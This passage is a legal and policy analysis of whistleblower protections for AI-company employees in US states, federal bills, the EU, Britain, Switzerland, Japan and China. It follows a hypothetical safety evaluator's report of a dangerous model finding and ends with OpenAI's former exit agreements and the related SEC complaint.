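Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, in the last weeks of bargaining, narrowed that protection to covered employees. When the San Francisco Public Press asked who had wanted the changes and why, the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, could not recall the details, and a spokesperson declined to name the people involved.

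The Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, had supported early drafts of SB 53 but criticised the final one. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the balance it struck. Gandhi said AI companies feared that insiders would reveal proprietary information, and that the more people the law protected, the more might use it unfairly. The worry about proprietary information would be more persuasive if the law protected statements to the press, but it protects reports to government and to people inside the company. A contractor who writes to the attorney general reveals little to competitors.

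Under section 1107.1, a covered employee may report a danger before anyone has been hurt. The Public Press also reported that, apart from predictions of mass catastrophe, the law protects employees only after someone has been hurt, but this seems to misread the statute. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require harm, but that definition determines which employees are covered, not what they may report. Wiener was right to tell the newspaper that the law protects reports made "before or after" the harm. This does not answer the critics' complaint about the high threshold.

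The best defence of the law is that every employee, covered or not, may report a violation of SB 53 itself. Such a violation breaks state law, so section 1102.5 protects anyone who reports it, and section 1107.1 expressly preserves that right. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Developers must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An engineer outside the safety team who learns that the company skipped a test promised in its framework can report that to the attorney general.

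This answers part of the criticism by giving ordinary staff a way to report broken promises. But the company writes those promises, and a vague framework leaves employees few violations to report. An engineer who discovers a new danger that the framework does not mention still has to be a covered employee to report it, or find another law that the company has broken.

### New York and Illinois

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have offices in New York, where the law would protect the evaluator much better. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects workers who report an activity they reasonably believe breaks the law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It sets no minimum number of deaths and does not restrict how the harm must come about. It also protects workers who object to such an activity or refuse to take part in it, whether or not doing so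 is part of their job.

An employee in New York must normally make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before going to a public body. Our evaluator has already made that effort. The statute waives this requirement in some cases, such as when the danger is imminent and serious or when the employee reasonably believes that the employer would destroy evidence.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes duties much like SB 53's on large AI developers and requires them to report most incidents within 72 hours. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the state will rely on its existing whistleblower law to protect AI employees. That law probably serves them better than a copy of California's chapter would have. The RAISE Act still helps them by creating new violations they can report.

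In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's online portal, which accepts anonymous complaints. The alert named no company or investigation, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). It invited reports from any worker with inside knowledge, but the invitation does not itself protect them from retaliation. If the evaluator in San Francisco used the portal to report a breach of law, section 1102.5 would probably apply, because it protects reports to government agencies and does not limit them to California's. SB 53 covers reports of danger made to "the Attorney General", but in a California statute that normally means California's, so a warning sent to New York about a catastrophic risk may have no protection.

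Danger to the public is also enough in Illinois, where the Whistleblower Act protects an employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. LawAI contrasts this wording with SB 53. Few people build frontier models in Illinois, so for now the law matters mainly as an example for other states.

The state's new AI law, SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its provisions for covered employees follow SB 53 but add state recipients, including the emergency management agency. Another clause bars retaliation for disclosing any violation of the new law in good faith, and doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure. According to METR's guide, it may therefore protect an employee who goes to the press or the public. That would come close to what the Right to Warn signers asked for, but only for violations,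 and a court could still read the usual limits into the clause.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. It would apply to every US employer, whatever the size of its models, and would protect reports on two subjects (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025).

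One kind of problem the bill covers is an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo about OpenAI's defences against foreign theft appears to describe such a lapse, though no California statute clearly protected the memo. The bill might not have covered sending it to the board, because the bill protects internal reports to supervisors and to other people "working for the employer" who can act on the problem, and an outside director may be neither.

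The other subject is an "AI violation", which means any breach of federal law in developing, deploying or using AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" when AI may pose a "substantial and specific danger" to national security or to the public's health or safety. The report may go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, Congress or the right people inside the company, but the list doesn't include journalists or outside research organisations.

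Courts have experience with the phrase "substantial and specific danger", which comes from the law on federal employees, and they do not require a catastrophe. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling *The Washington Post* that she had too few officers to keep people safe. A federal appeals court considered how likely, how soon and how severe the harm would be, and in 2010 it ruled in her favour over a warning about reduced patrols on a busy parkway. An AI evaluator would find likelihood the hardest of these to show, because the company could argue that very few users want to build a bomb and that those who do can find instructions elsewhere.

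Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words before that phrase, "failure to appropriately respond," which they say have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. They argue that an employee would have to establish both a danger and an inadequate response, and that the bill does not define an appropriate response. A company could then point to anything it had done, however superficial, and argue that the employee had no protection.

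Our evaluator's managers read the report, decided that the risk was acceptable and launched. The company would call that a considered response, while the evaluator would say that launching an unchanged model is no response at all. The bill reduces this problem by also protecting reports of conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" is a violation. The evaluator would not have to convince a court that the response was inadequate, only that a reasonable person could have thought so.

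The wording is a bigger problem for an employee's first report. When the evaluator tells a manager about the test result, the company has not yet had a chance to respond, so there may be no company failure for the evaluator to report. A manager who fired the evaluator that afternoon could argue that the bill did not apply. This is an odd result for a bill that otherwise encourages internal reporting.

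Congress might have wanted the words to exclude dangers that a company has found and is already fixing. That is a weak reason to keep them, because a company that is handling a danger well loses little if the law forbids it to punish the person who pointed it out.

The bill has other gaps. It does not cover violations of state law, so an employee who reports a violation of SB 53 would still depend on California's protection. It also does not explicitly protect someone who refuses an unlawful order or helps a colleague make a report.

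### The defence bill and the Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, offered an amendment that would add nearly the same text to the defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. The original already covers contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment strengthens it by adding them.

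That same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a much longer proposal for comment. Section 113 of *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026) copies much of Grassley's bill but changes what an employee may report. It drops the disputed words and defines an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law. Employees could still report dangers, because the draft also protects the kinds of disclosures that federal employees can make under the Whistleblower Protection Act.

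This probably helps the evaluator, who would have to show a reasonable belief in the danger but nothing about the company's response. The borrowed rules also protect people who refuse an order that would require them to break the law, while Grassley's bill does not expressly do so. But the rules were written for government agencies, and courts would have to work out what some of them mean in a private company. The rules do not list danger to national security separately, and the draft has no category for security vulnerabilities, so a memo like Aschenbrenner's would be harder to protect. Other parts of the draft would create federal duties on safety frameworks and audits, and employees could report breaches of those duties. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

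On 23 July 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act as a separate bill. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the larger draft. The sponsors' summary lists audits, incident reports and risk assessments but no whistleblower protection (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Ripon Advance, 2026). If Congress enacted those duties alone, employees in California could still report a breach under section 1102.5, which covers violations of federal law. Employees in states with weaker statutes might have no protection for the same report. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a committee to take up the bill in September and to add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

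None of these AI bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Grassley's bill was still before the Senate's health, education, labor and pensions committee in July, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Twenty-two organisations had written to that committee's chairman in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. AIP's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025* lists no action on the House version since its introduction. The defence amendment was still a proposal in August, and the whistleblower section of the Great American AI Act is still only in the discussion draft.

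### Contractors, outside testers and staff whose job is to report risk

The table applies each law to the explosives finding, assuming the evaluator works where the law applies and the launch broke no other law. It also shows whether an independent contractor doing the same work would be protected.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Does it protect a report of the explosives finding? | Does it cover independent contractors? |
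|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | In force | No | No |
| California, SB 53 | In force | No | No |
| New York, section 740 | In force | Probably | Yes |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | In force | Probably | Only some |
| Federal contractor statutes | In force | Possibly, if the employer has a federal contract | Subcontractors' staff and some individuals |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | In committee when last recorded | Probably, but the company could dispute it | Yes |
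| Great American AI Act, section 113 | Discussion draft | Probably | Yes |

California's exclusion of contractors matters because AI companies often hire them to attack models to find weaknesses and to run safety evaluations. Some of these contractors may legally be employees, whatever their contracts say. For most Labor Code purposes, California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company shows, among other things, that the work is outside its usual business. An AI developer would find that hard to show for someone who tests its models full time, although the rule has many exceptions.

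Gitau and colleagues point out that even Grassley's bill would not protect researchers at outside evaluation organisations from retaliation by a developer, because they are neither its employees nor its contractors. Such a researcher may test an unreleased model under an agreement between their organisation and the developer, and may discover that the developer has published only the favourable results. If the researcher reported this, the developer could stop giving the organisation access to its models, and the other researchers there would become more cautious about reporting problems. The proposed remedy is to cover anyone a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

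*Lawson v. FMR* (2014) is a partial precedent. The Supreme Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of a listed company's private contractors, but in that case the employees' own employer had retaliated against them. An evaluation organisation may fully support its researcher and still lose its access.

Employees whose job is to report risk need a law that protects duty speech, meaning reports made as part of the job. Section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 both protect it expressly. SB 53 does not mention duty speech, but its protections cover only people who are responsible for risk, so a court that excluded reports made as part of their work would leave almost nothing protected. Grassley's bill does not mention duty speech either. Complaints under the bill would go first to the Labor Department, whose review board has protected duty speech under Sarbanes-Oxley, but a federal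 court hearing a case under the new law would not have to follow the board.

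## Whistleblower law in the EU, Britain, Switzerland, Japan and China

In New York, the evaluator could report the explosives finding as a danger to the public even if the launch broke no law. British law is similar. EU law protects people who report legal breaches, including, since August 2026, breaches of the EU's AI Act. Switzerland has no whistleblower statute for private companies. An evaluator who moved from London to Munich or Zurich would have to describe the same test results differently and report them to different people.

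### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive (*Directive (EU) 2019/1937*) sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law. Germany did this in 2023, about eighteen months late. According to a guide by Koivula and Koch, all member states had adopted a law by July 2025, but the Commission had not yet confirmed that those laws met the directive's standards.

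The directive covers far more people than SB 53. Besides employees, it protects self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees, suppliers' staff, former employees and job applicants who learned of a breach while being interviewed. It also partly closes a gap that Gitau and colleagues found in Grassley's bill. A researcher at an outside evaluation organisation can report a developer that they deal with through work, and the directive forbids retaliation against the researcher's organisation, including early cancellation of a contract. A developer in Paris therefore could not lawfully end a testing contract to punish the organisation for its researcher's report.

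The report must concern a breach of EU law in an area that the directive lists, such as product safety, public health, consumer protection or network security. Breaches include conduct that follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. Employees may also report breaches that are very likely to happen and attempts to conceal breaches. They need reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that the directive covers it, so they keep their protection if they make a reasonable mistake about the law. The directive does not cover dangers that involve no breach. Member states may go further, and Germany also covers crimes and some lesser offences against rules that protect life or health.

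In the EU, companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel. They have seven days to acknowledge a report and another three months to tell the whistleblower what they are doing about it. Each member country decides whether companies must accept anonymous reports.

Our evaluator has told only their managers. The directive protects internal reports made through the channels and procedures it describes, and a German court could hold that telling a manager doesn't qualify. Germany's ordinary dismissal rules would still help, but the evaluator would be safer if they also sent the finding to the company's reporting office.

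The evaluator could also go straight to a public authority. Member states must encourage employees to report internally first where that would work and carries no risk of retaliation, but they cannot require it. Germany's main external reporting office, at the Federal Office of Justice, also advises people before they report.

The directive protects public disclosure in fewer circumstances. An employee may go public after an authority has failed to take appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. They may do so immediately if they reasonably believe that the breach could be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible. The same applies if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success. AI companies release models so often that three months is a long wait, so the exception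 for imminent danger matters a great deal. It would be easiest to invoke when a company is about to publish a model's weights, since nobody can recall them afterwards.

These rules come close to what the Right to Warn signers wanted, but they would not clearly have helped Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed over how he communicated with METR. A private message to a nonprofit is neither a report to an authority nor a disclosure to the public, so an employee in Munich might have more protection for telling a newspaper than for telling METR, even if they considered METR the most competent recipient.

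### Reporting a breach of the AI Act

*Article 87* of the EU's AI Act applies the directive to reports of infringements of the Act. Protection began on 2 August 2026. Koivula and Koch warned that national law might not catch up in time, and it may not have. A directive does not normally bind a private employer until a member state has put it into national law, so a company in Munich could argue that the evaluator is not protected until Germany's statute mentions the AI Act. The evaluator could reply that the AI Act is a regulation, which applies directly, or that the German statute already covers the Act because it is a product safety law. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) makes the product safety argument.

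The AI Act creates many more duties for an employee to point to than California law does. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, every provider of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Extra duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Union's *Article 55* requires their providers to:

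- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Because of the last duty, an employee in Munich who wrote a memo about weak security, as Leopold Aschenbrenner did, could now send it through the proper channel as a report of a suspected breach, at least if the memo concerned a model on the EU market.

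It is harder to say whether the explosives finding shows a breach. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach or foreseeable harm to, for example, public safety. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Conventional explosives are not on that list, but unlike SB 53's list, it only gives examples.

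The company could argue that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities because older models give the same help, or that one bombing is not harm at scale. It could also argue that the managers had assessed the risk, but this is weak because the Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks as well as assess them, and the managers launched the model unchanged. The evaluator would need only reasonable grounds to think that the finding showed a breach, and would not have to win these arguments. A test result showing serious help with a bombing probably provides those grounds.

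### Dangers outside the AI Act

The timing of a report may also matter, because the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a company places the model on the market or puts it into service. An evaluator who reports a week before launch can still say that a breach is very likely, which the whistleblower directive covers. But if the evaluator finds the same danger in an early prototype with no planned launch, there may be no breach to report.

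There is a larger gap for models that a company uses only internally. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether an employee could report a risk that arises only from internal use. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission interprets "placing on the market" to include some internal use, namely processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The FAQ does not bind the courts, and a model used only to help researchers in San Francisco build its successor could fall outside even this interpretation.

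OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Act covered the attack but might not cover future incidents. If a company has no duty to report an incident, an employee cannot report its silence as a breach of that duty.

Some safety dissent does not concern a breach of the law. Jacob Coxon complained that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing towards superintelligence, but the AI Act does not forbid such a race. The Act also does not require a company to keep a voluntary promise to pause development, unless the company relies on that promise to show that it complies.

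### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office opened an online tool for whistleblowers on 24 November 2025. Anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can use it anonymously and in any official EU language. A secure inbox lets the office ask follow-up questions without learning who they are. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the office confirms receipt within seven working days and decides within fourteen whether it can handle the case. It aims to report on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

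The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which advised on the tool's policies, calls it the world's first such channel for AI. Three staff members receive all the reports, and they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. The office also invites reports about activities that could endanger health, fundamental rights or public trust, even if they don't break the AI Act. The law behind the tool covers less, so an employee who reports a lawful danger gets confidentiality but may have no protection if the employer identifies them.

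The European Commission does not appear to have published figures on how many people have used its whistleblower tool, and there are none on the official page, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. A low number might mean that there is little to report, that employees do not trust the tool or that they have never heard of it. Companies that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice have some reason to publicise their own procedures. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the code lists annual reminders of a company's whistleblower policy as an example of a healthy risk culture.

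The office can do much more with a report than California's attorney general can. Since 2 August it has been able to demand documents, test models itself and, in serious cases, require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On 24 August it sent model providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed as a result, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

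A company can answer such questions selectively, so the office still needs information from insiders, especially with so few staff. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the model evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began.

A researcher in San Francisco can also use the tool, but the directive would not protect them from retaliation unless EU law governed their contract.

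### The European Court of Human Rights

Employees whose reports fall outside these statutes may still be protected by the right to free expression in Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention is separate from the EU and binds Britain and Switzerland as well as Germany. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints against states, so an employee cannot sue a company there. But an employee who loses in the national courts can complain to it that those courts failed to protect their freedom of speech. National courts also take account of the Court's rulings when they decide whether a dismissal was lawful.

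The court set out its approach in *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). Iacob Guja, who ran the press office of Moldova's Prosecutor General, had given a newspaper two letters that suggested political interference in a criminal case, and lost his job for it. The court ruled in his favour. Yurttaguel (2024) lists the six criteria it used:

1. which channel the employee used;
2. the public interest in the information;
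3. whether the information was authentic;
4. whether the employee acted in good faith;
5. the damage to the employer;
6. the severity of the penalty.

Brigitte Heinisch's case is closer to the evaluator's. She was a geriatric nurse in Berlin who, with colleagues, repeatedly told managers that the nursing home was understaffed and did not document care properly. An inspection also found serious shortcomings. She eventually lodged a criminal complaint against the company, which dismissed her, and the German courts upheld the dismissal. In *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights found that Germany had violated her freedom of expression. The court accepted that the allegations damaged the company, but gave more weight to the public interest in how it cared for vulnerable people, and noted that she had first raised the problem internally.

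Raphaël Halet, who worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg, gave a journalist tax documents of multinational companies. The conduct he disclosed was mostly legal, and a Luxembourg court fined him €1,000 for the leak. A chamber of the European Court of Human Rights upheld his conviction in 2021, but the Grand Chamber reversed that ruling in 2023 by twelve votes to five (Voorhoof 2023). The majority in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) criticised the national courts for interpreting the public interest too narrowly and for considering only the harm to PwC. The majority also considered the theft of data and the harm to PwC's customers, and still found that the public interest outweighed all of these harms.

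The *Halet* judgment recognises a public interest in three kinds of information. In decreasing order of weight, they concern illegal acts, legal but reprehensible conduct, and matters of serious public controversy. Information that a company knowingly launched a model that helps bombers could fall into the second category, even if the launch broke no rule. The argument that frontier developers are moving too fast would probably fall into the third.

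An evaluator with a test result can meet the authenticity criterion more easily than a researcher with a forecast. In *Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021), the court sided with a hospital that had dismissed a doctor for reporting a colleague for euthanasia, because he had not checked the paper files that would have disproved his suspicion. An AI employee who reports a dangerous model outside the company without first checking the available results risks losing protection for the same reason. Outcomes are also hard to predict, because judges weigh all six criteria after the disclosure, and cases can take years. Halet won almost seven years after his first conviction.

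### Britain

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who report a danger even if no law has been broken. It covers information that tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, damage to the environment, a danger to someone's health or safety, or an attempt to conceal any of these. Hogan Lovells' *The global rise of whistleblowing regulations and protections* notes that the Employment Rights Act 2025 expressly adds sexual harassment. Protection starts on the first day of work and covers agency staff and some contractors, but not people who are genuinely in business for themselves.

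The worker must reasonably believe that the information shows one of these things and that disclosing it is in the public interest. In *Babula v. Waltham Forest College* (2007), the Court of Appeal held that a belief can be reasonable and still be wrong. For the safety category, the worker must believe that someone's safety has been, is being or is likely to be endangered, with no minimum number of deaths or list of weapons. The evaluator in London would probably meet this test, because giving bomb-making help to a large number of users endangers people even if a bombing remains unlikely.

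The disclosure has to contain information, and test results would be enough. An evaluator who tells a manager only that the launch feels reckless has expressed an opinion, which a tribunal might not protect.

British protection also applies wherever the danger is and whichever country's law the company broke. A researcher at Google DeepMind in London could therefore tell a manager about a suspected breach of the EU AI Act or SB 53 and be protected under British law, even though SB 53's protections probably do not apply in London.

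The Act is less helpful if the evaluator wants to report outside the company. The government keeps a list of "prescribed persons", mostly regulators, who can each receive reports on particular subjects. A worker can report to one of them if the worker reasonably believes that the matter falls under that person's responsibilities and that the information is substantially true. The Information Commissioner is on the list for data protection, and members of Parliament are on it for any subject that another prescribed person covers. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, does not appear to be on the list, and neither does any other body with general responsibility for AI safety.

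The Health and Safety Executive and local authorities are on the list for dangers to the public from work activities. A lawyer could argue that launching an AI model falls under that heading. But their inspectors have no experience of testing AI models, so the evaluator would be taking a legal risk to report a finding to people who could do little with it.

A report to the AI Security Institute would therefore have to meet the same stricter test as a report to a journalist. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must have a further justification, such as having already told the employer. The disclosure must also be reasonable in all the circumstances, including who receives it. Our evaluator has already told the managers, and a specialist government institute is easier to justify than a newspaper, so a tribunal might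 well accept the disclosure. But the evaluator could not be sure in advance. The government could remove most of the uncertainty by adding the institute to the list, which it could do without a new Act of Parliament.

The 1998 Act protects a worker's disclosure, but not everything the worker does to prepare for it. In *Bolton School v. Evans* (2006), a teacher broke into his school's computer network to prove it was insecure, then reported the weakness. The Court of Appeal held the school could discipline him for the break-in. An AI employee who searches files outside their own work for evidence of a danger runs the same risk. The EU directive goes further and removes liability for obtaining the reported information, unless obtaining it was a crime in itself.

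### Switzerland

Switzerland has no whistleblower statute for employees of private companies. The government proposed one twice, and Parliament rejected the second version in March 2020. Under general contract law, employees owe their employer loyalty and confidentiality, and they have limited protection against abusive dismissal.

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court has allowed exceptions to the duty of confidentiality, but an employee must normally go to the employer first, then to the competent authority if the employer does nothing, and to the public only if the authority also fails to act. The evaluator in Zurich has already gone to the employer. Going to an authority is difficult because Switzerland has none for frontier AI, and a court might ask why the evaluator had reported a lawful launch to anyone.

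An evaluator in Zurich who reports to the EU's AI Office could be prosecuted. Article 273 of the Swiss Criminal Code makes it a crime to give a business secret to a foreign authority, and a prosecutor could treat unpublished test results as a business secret. The offence requires a connection to Swiss interests, so it might not cover the secrets of an American company with an office in Zurich. The evaluator should talk to a Swiss lawyer before contacting the AI Office.

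### The explosives finding in three cities

The table assumes that the evaluator works under a local contract and has already told the managers.

| Who receives the finding | London | Munich | Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Protected as a danger to safety | Probably protected if it goes through the reporting channel as a suspected AI Act breach | No special statute, but dismissal could be abusive |
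| A national authority | Protected if the authority is prescribed for the subject, and otherwise under the stricter test | Probably protected, with no need to report internally first | Only after the employer has failed to act |
| The EU's AI Office | Possibly protected under the stricter test | Probably protected | No special protection, and possibly a crime |
| A journalist | Possibly protected if it is reasonable in all the circumstances | Protected if an authority has failed to act or the danger is imminent | Only as a last resort |

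Of the three cities, Munich is the best place for an evaluator who wants a regulator to intervene, if the finding can count as a breach. London is better for an evaluator who can show a danger but no breach and is content to raise it inside the company. If all three evaluators worked for the same developer, the one in Munich could report their shared test results to the AI Office with the least personal risk. The directive would also protect colleagues who helped confidentially with the report, but perhaps not those on British or Swiss contracts.

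### Japan and China

Japan has had a Whistleblower Protection Act since 2006. In June 2025, parliament passed amendments to strengthen it, with effect from 1 December 2026. Hogan Lovells reports that the amendments bar companies from asking workers not to report and from trying to identify a whistleblower without good reason. They also protect freelancers and introduce criminal penalties for retaliation.

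Even after the amendments, an employee may report only breaches of listed statutes that carry criminal or administrative penalties. Japan's main AI law, the AI Promotion Act of 2025, imposes no penalties on developers. A researcher at Sakana AI in Tokyo who made the explosives finding would therefore have to connect it to another statute, much as an employee in California would under section 1102.5.

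China has no general whistleblower statute for private companies. Its Work Safety Law forbids employers to punish workers who report workplace hazards, and since 2021 market regulators have offered larger rewards to insiders who report serious violations. These rules encourage employees to inform the government, but they would give a DeepSeek researcher who reported a dangerous model little protection against retaliation by the company beyond the ordinary dismissal rules. Going to the press or a foreign organisation would be far riskier, because China's state secrets law covers science and technology and the authorities have wide discretion over what counts as secret.

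## Confidentiality, non-disparagement and equity clauses

An evaluator who has a legal right to report a danger may still have signed a contract that appears to forbid it. AI companies routinely ask new staff to sign a nondisclosure agreement, and some have asked departing staff to accept further restrictions to keep shares they had already earned. Courts will not enforce all of these terms, but an employee who has read only the contract may not know that.

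### How the clauses work

Besides NDAs and non-disparagement clauses, three other kinds of term can discourage safety dissent:

- A secrecy clause forbids the employee to reveal what the agreement contains, or even that it exists.
- A forfeiture clause lets the company cancel vested equity if the employee refuses to sign an agreement or later breaks it.
- An exclusion clause lets a private company bar someone from the share sales it organises, which may be their only chance to turn shares into cash.

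NDAs are the easiest of these terms to justify because they protect trade secrets and the details of dangerous AI capabilities. A non-disparagement clause mainly protects the company's reputation. Whistleblower Network News, a site that supports whistleblowers, repeats the journalist Kelsey Piper's example that under OpenAI's old clause, a former employee could have broken the agreement by telling a friend that the company's latest research paper was poor.

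Secrecy clauses can also mislead outsiders. If a former employee's promise not to criticise a company is kept secret, their silence looks like approval to people who could discount it if they knew about the promise.

To enforce an ordinary NDA, a company must sue the former employee and prove a breach, which may draw attention to the criticism. If the contract allows forfeiture, the company can cancel the former employee's shares, and the former employee would have to sue to get them back.

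People excluded from share sales still own their shares, but shares in a private company are hard to sell. *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026, had about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until the company had gone public and a further waiting period had ended. The restriction was not a punishment, and Ho felt free to say publicly that AI companies were overvalued. But the shares were a "huge proportion" of his net worth, and a company that can choose who sells has considerable power over people in his position.

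### The OpenAI exit papers

Until 2024, OpenAI used all of these terms. It told new employees in their onboarding documents that they would have to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose their vested units, which were rights to a share of the company's profits. A general release is normally a promise not to sue, but OpenAI's also contained a lifelong non-disparagement clause and barred departing employees from acknowledging that the agreement existed.

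In at least two cases, OpenAI gave the departing employee seven days to sign. When people asked for more time to find a lawyer, company representatives warned them that not signing could affect their equity. One former employee hired a lawyer and refused the first version. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him he could not take part in future share sales.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. He expected to lose nearly $2 million in equity, which he estimated was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He told TIME that he had put his "freedom to speak up" first. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied, so he could criticise OpenAI but not reveal its secrets.

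Kelsey Piper described OpenAI's exit agreement in Vox on 17 May 2024. The next day Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that its exit documents should never have included a provision for cancelling it. He said he had not known about the provision.

On 22 May Vox published leaked company documents, including incorporation papers from April 2023, signed by Altman, that let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and decide who could sell shares. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took the documents to suggest that Altman knew about these powers. His signature is weak evidence of this, because chief executives sign many long documents prepared by lawyers. But Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, so some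 senior people knew about it before the press did.

The dispute over what Altman knew reached court in April 2025, when Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, filed a declaration in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to Fortune (2025), Markov said that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of OpenAI's practices and how involved he was in them. Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor, and no court appears to have ruled on his allegation.

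On 23 May 2024, OpenAI wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. Kokotajlo kept his equity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". A clause is mutual if the company has also promised not to criticise the employee. This exception probably affected a few senior people who had negotiated their own terms.

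The letter did not deal with exclusion from share sales. In June, CNBC reported that OpenAI had changed its rules so that current and former staff could sell on equal terms.

The threat to cancel equity worked even if OpenAI never cancelled anyone's, as it says and as may well be true. Most people who received the papers signed them, and the public did not know about the threat for about five years.

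### The complaint to the SEC

On 1 July 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, about a formal complaint they had recently filed. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that they asked the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from going to regulators. The letter alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that OpenAI had made staff give up the financial rewards Congress created for whistleblowers.

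Senator Grassley, who later introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, wrote to Altman on 1 August 2024. He asked for the revised agreements, the number of employees who had requested permission to speak to federal authorities since 2023, and the basis and outcome of any SEC investigation (Grassley, 2024).

The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the complaint. It usually investigates in private, so it may have closed the case, kept it open or never begun a full investigation. OpenAI had already changed its exit papers, but that alone would not have ruled out a penalty. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality statement even though KBR had agreed to correct it.

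### What other developers have used

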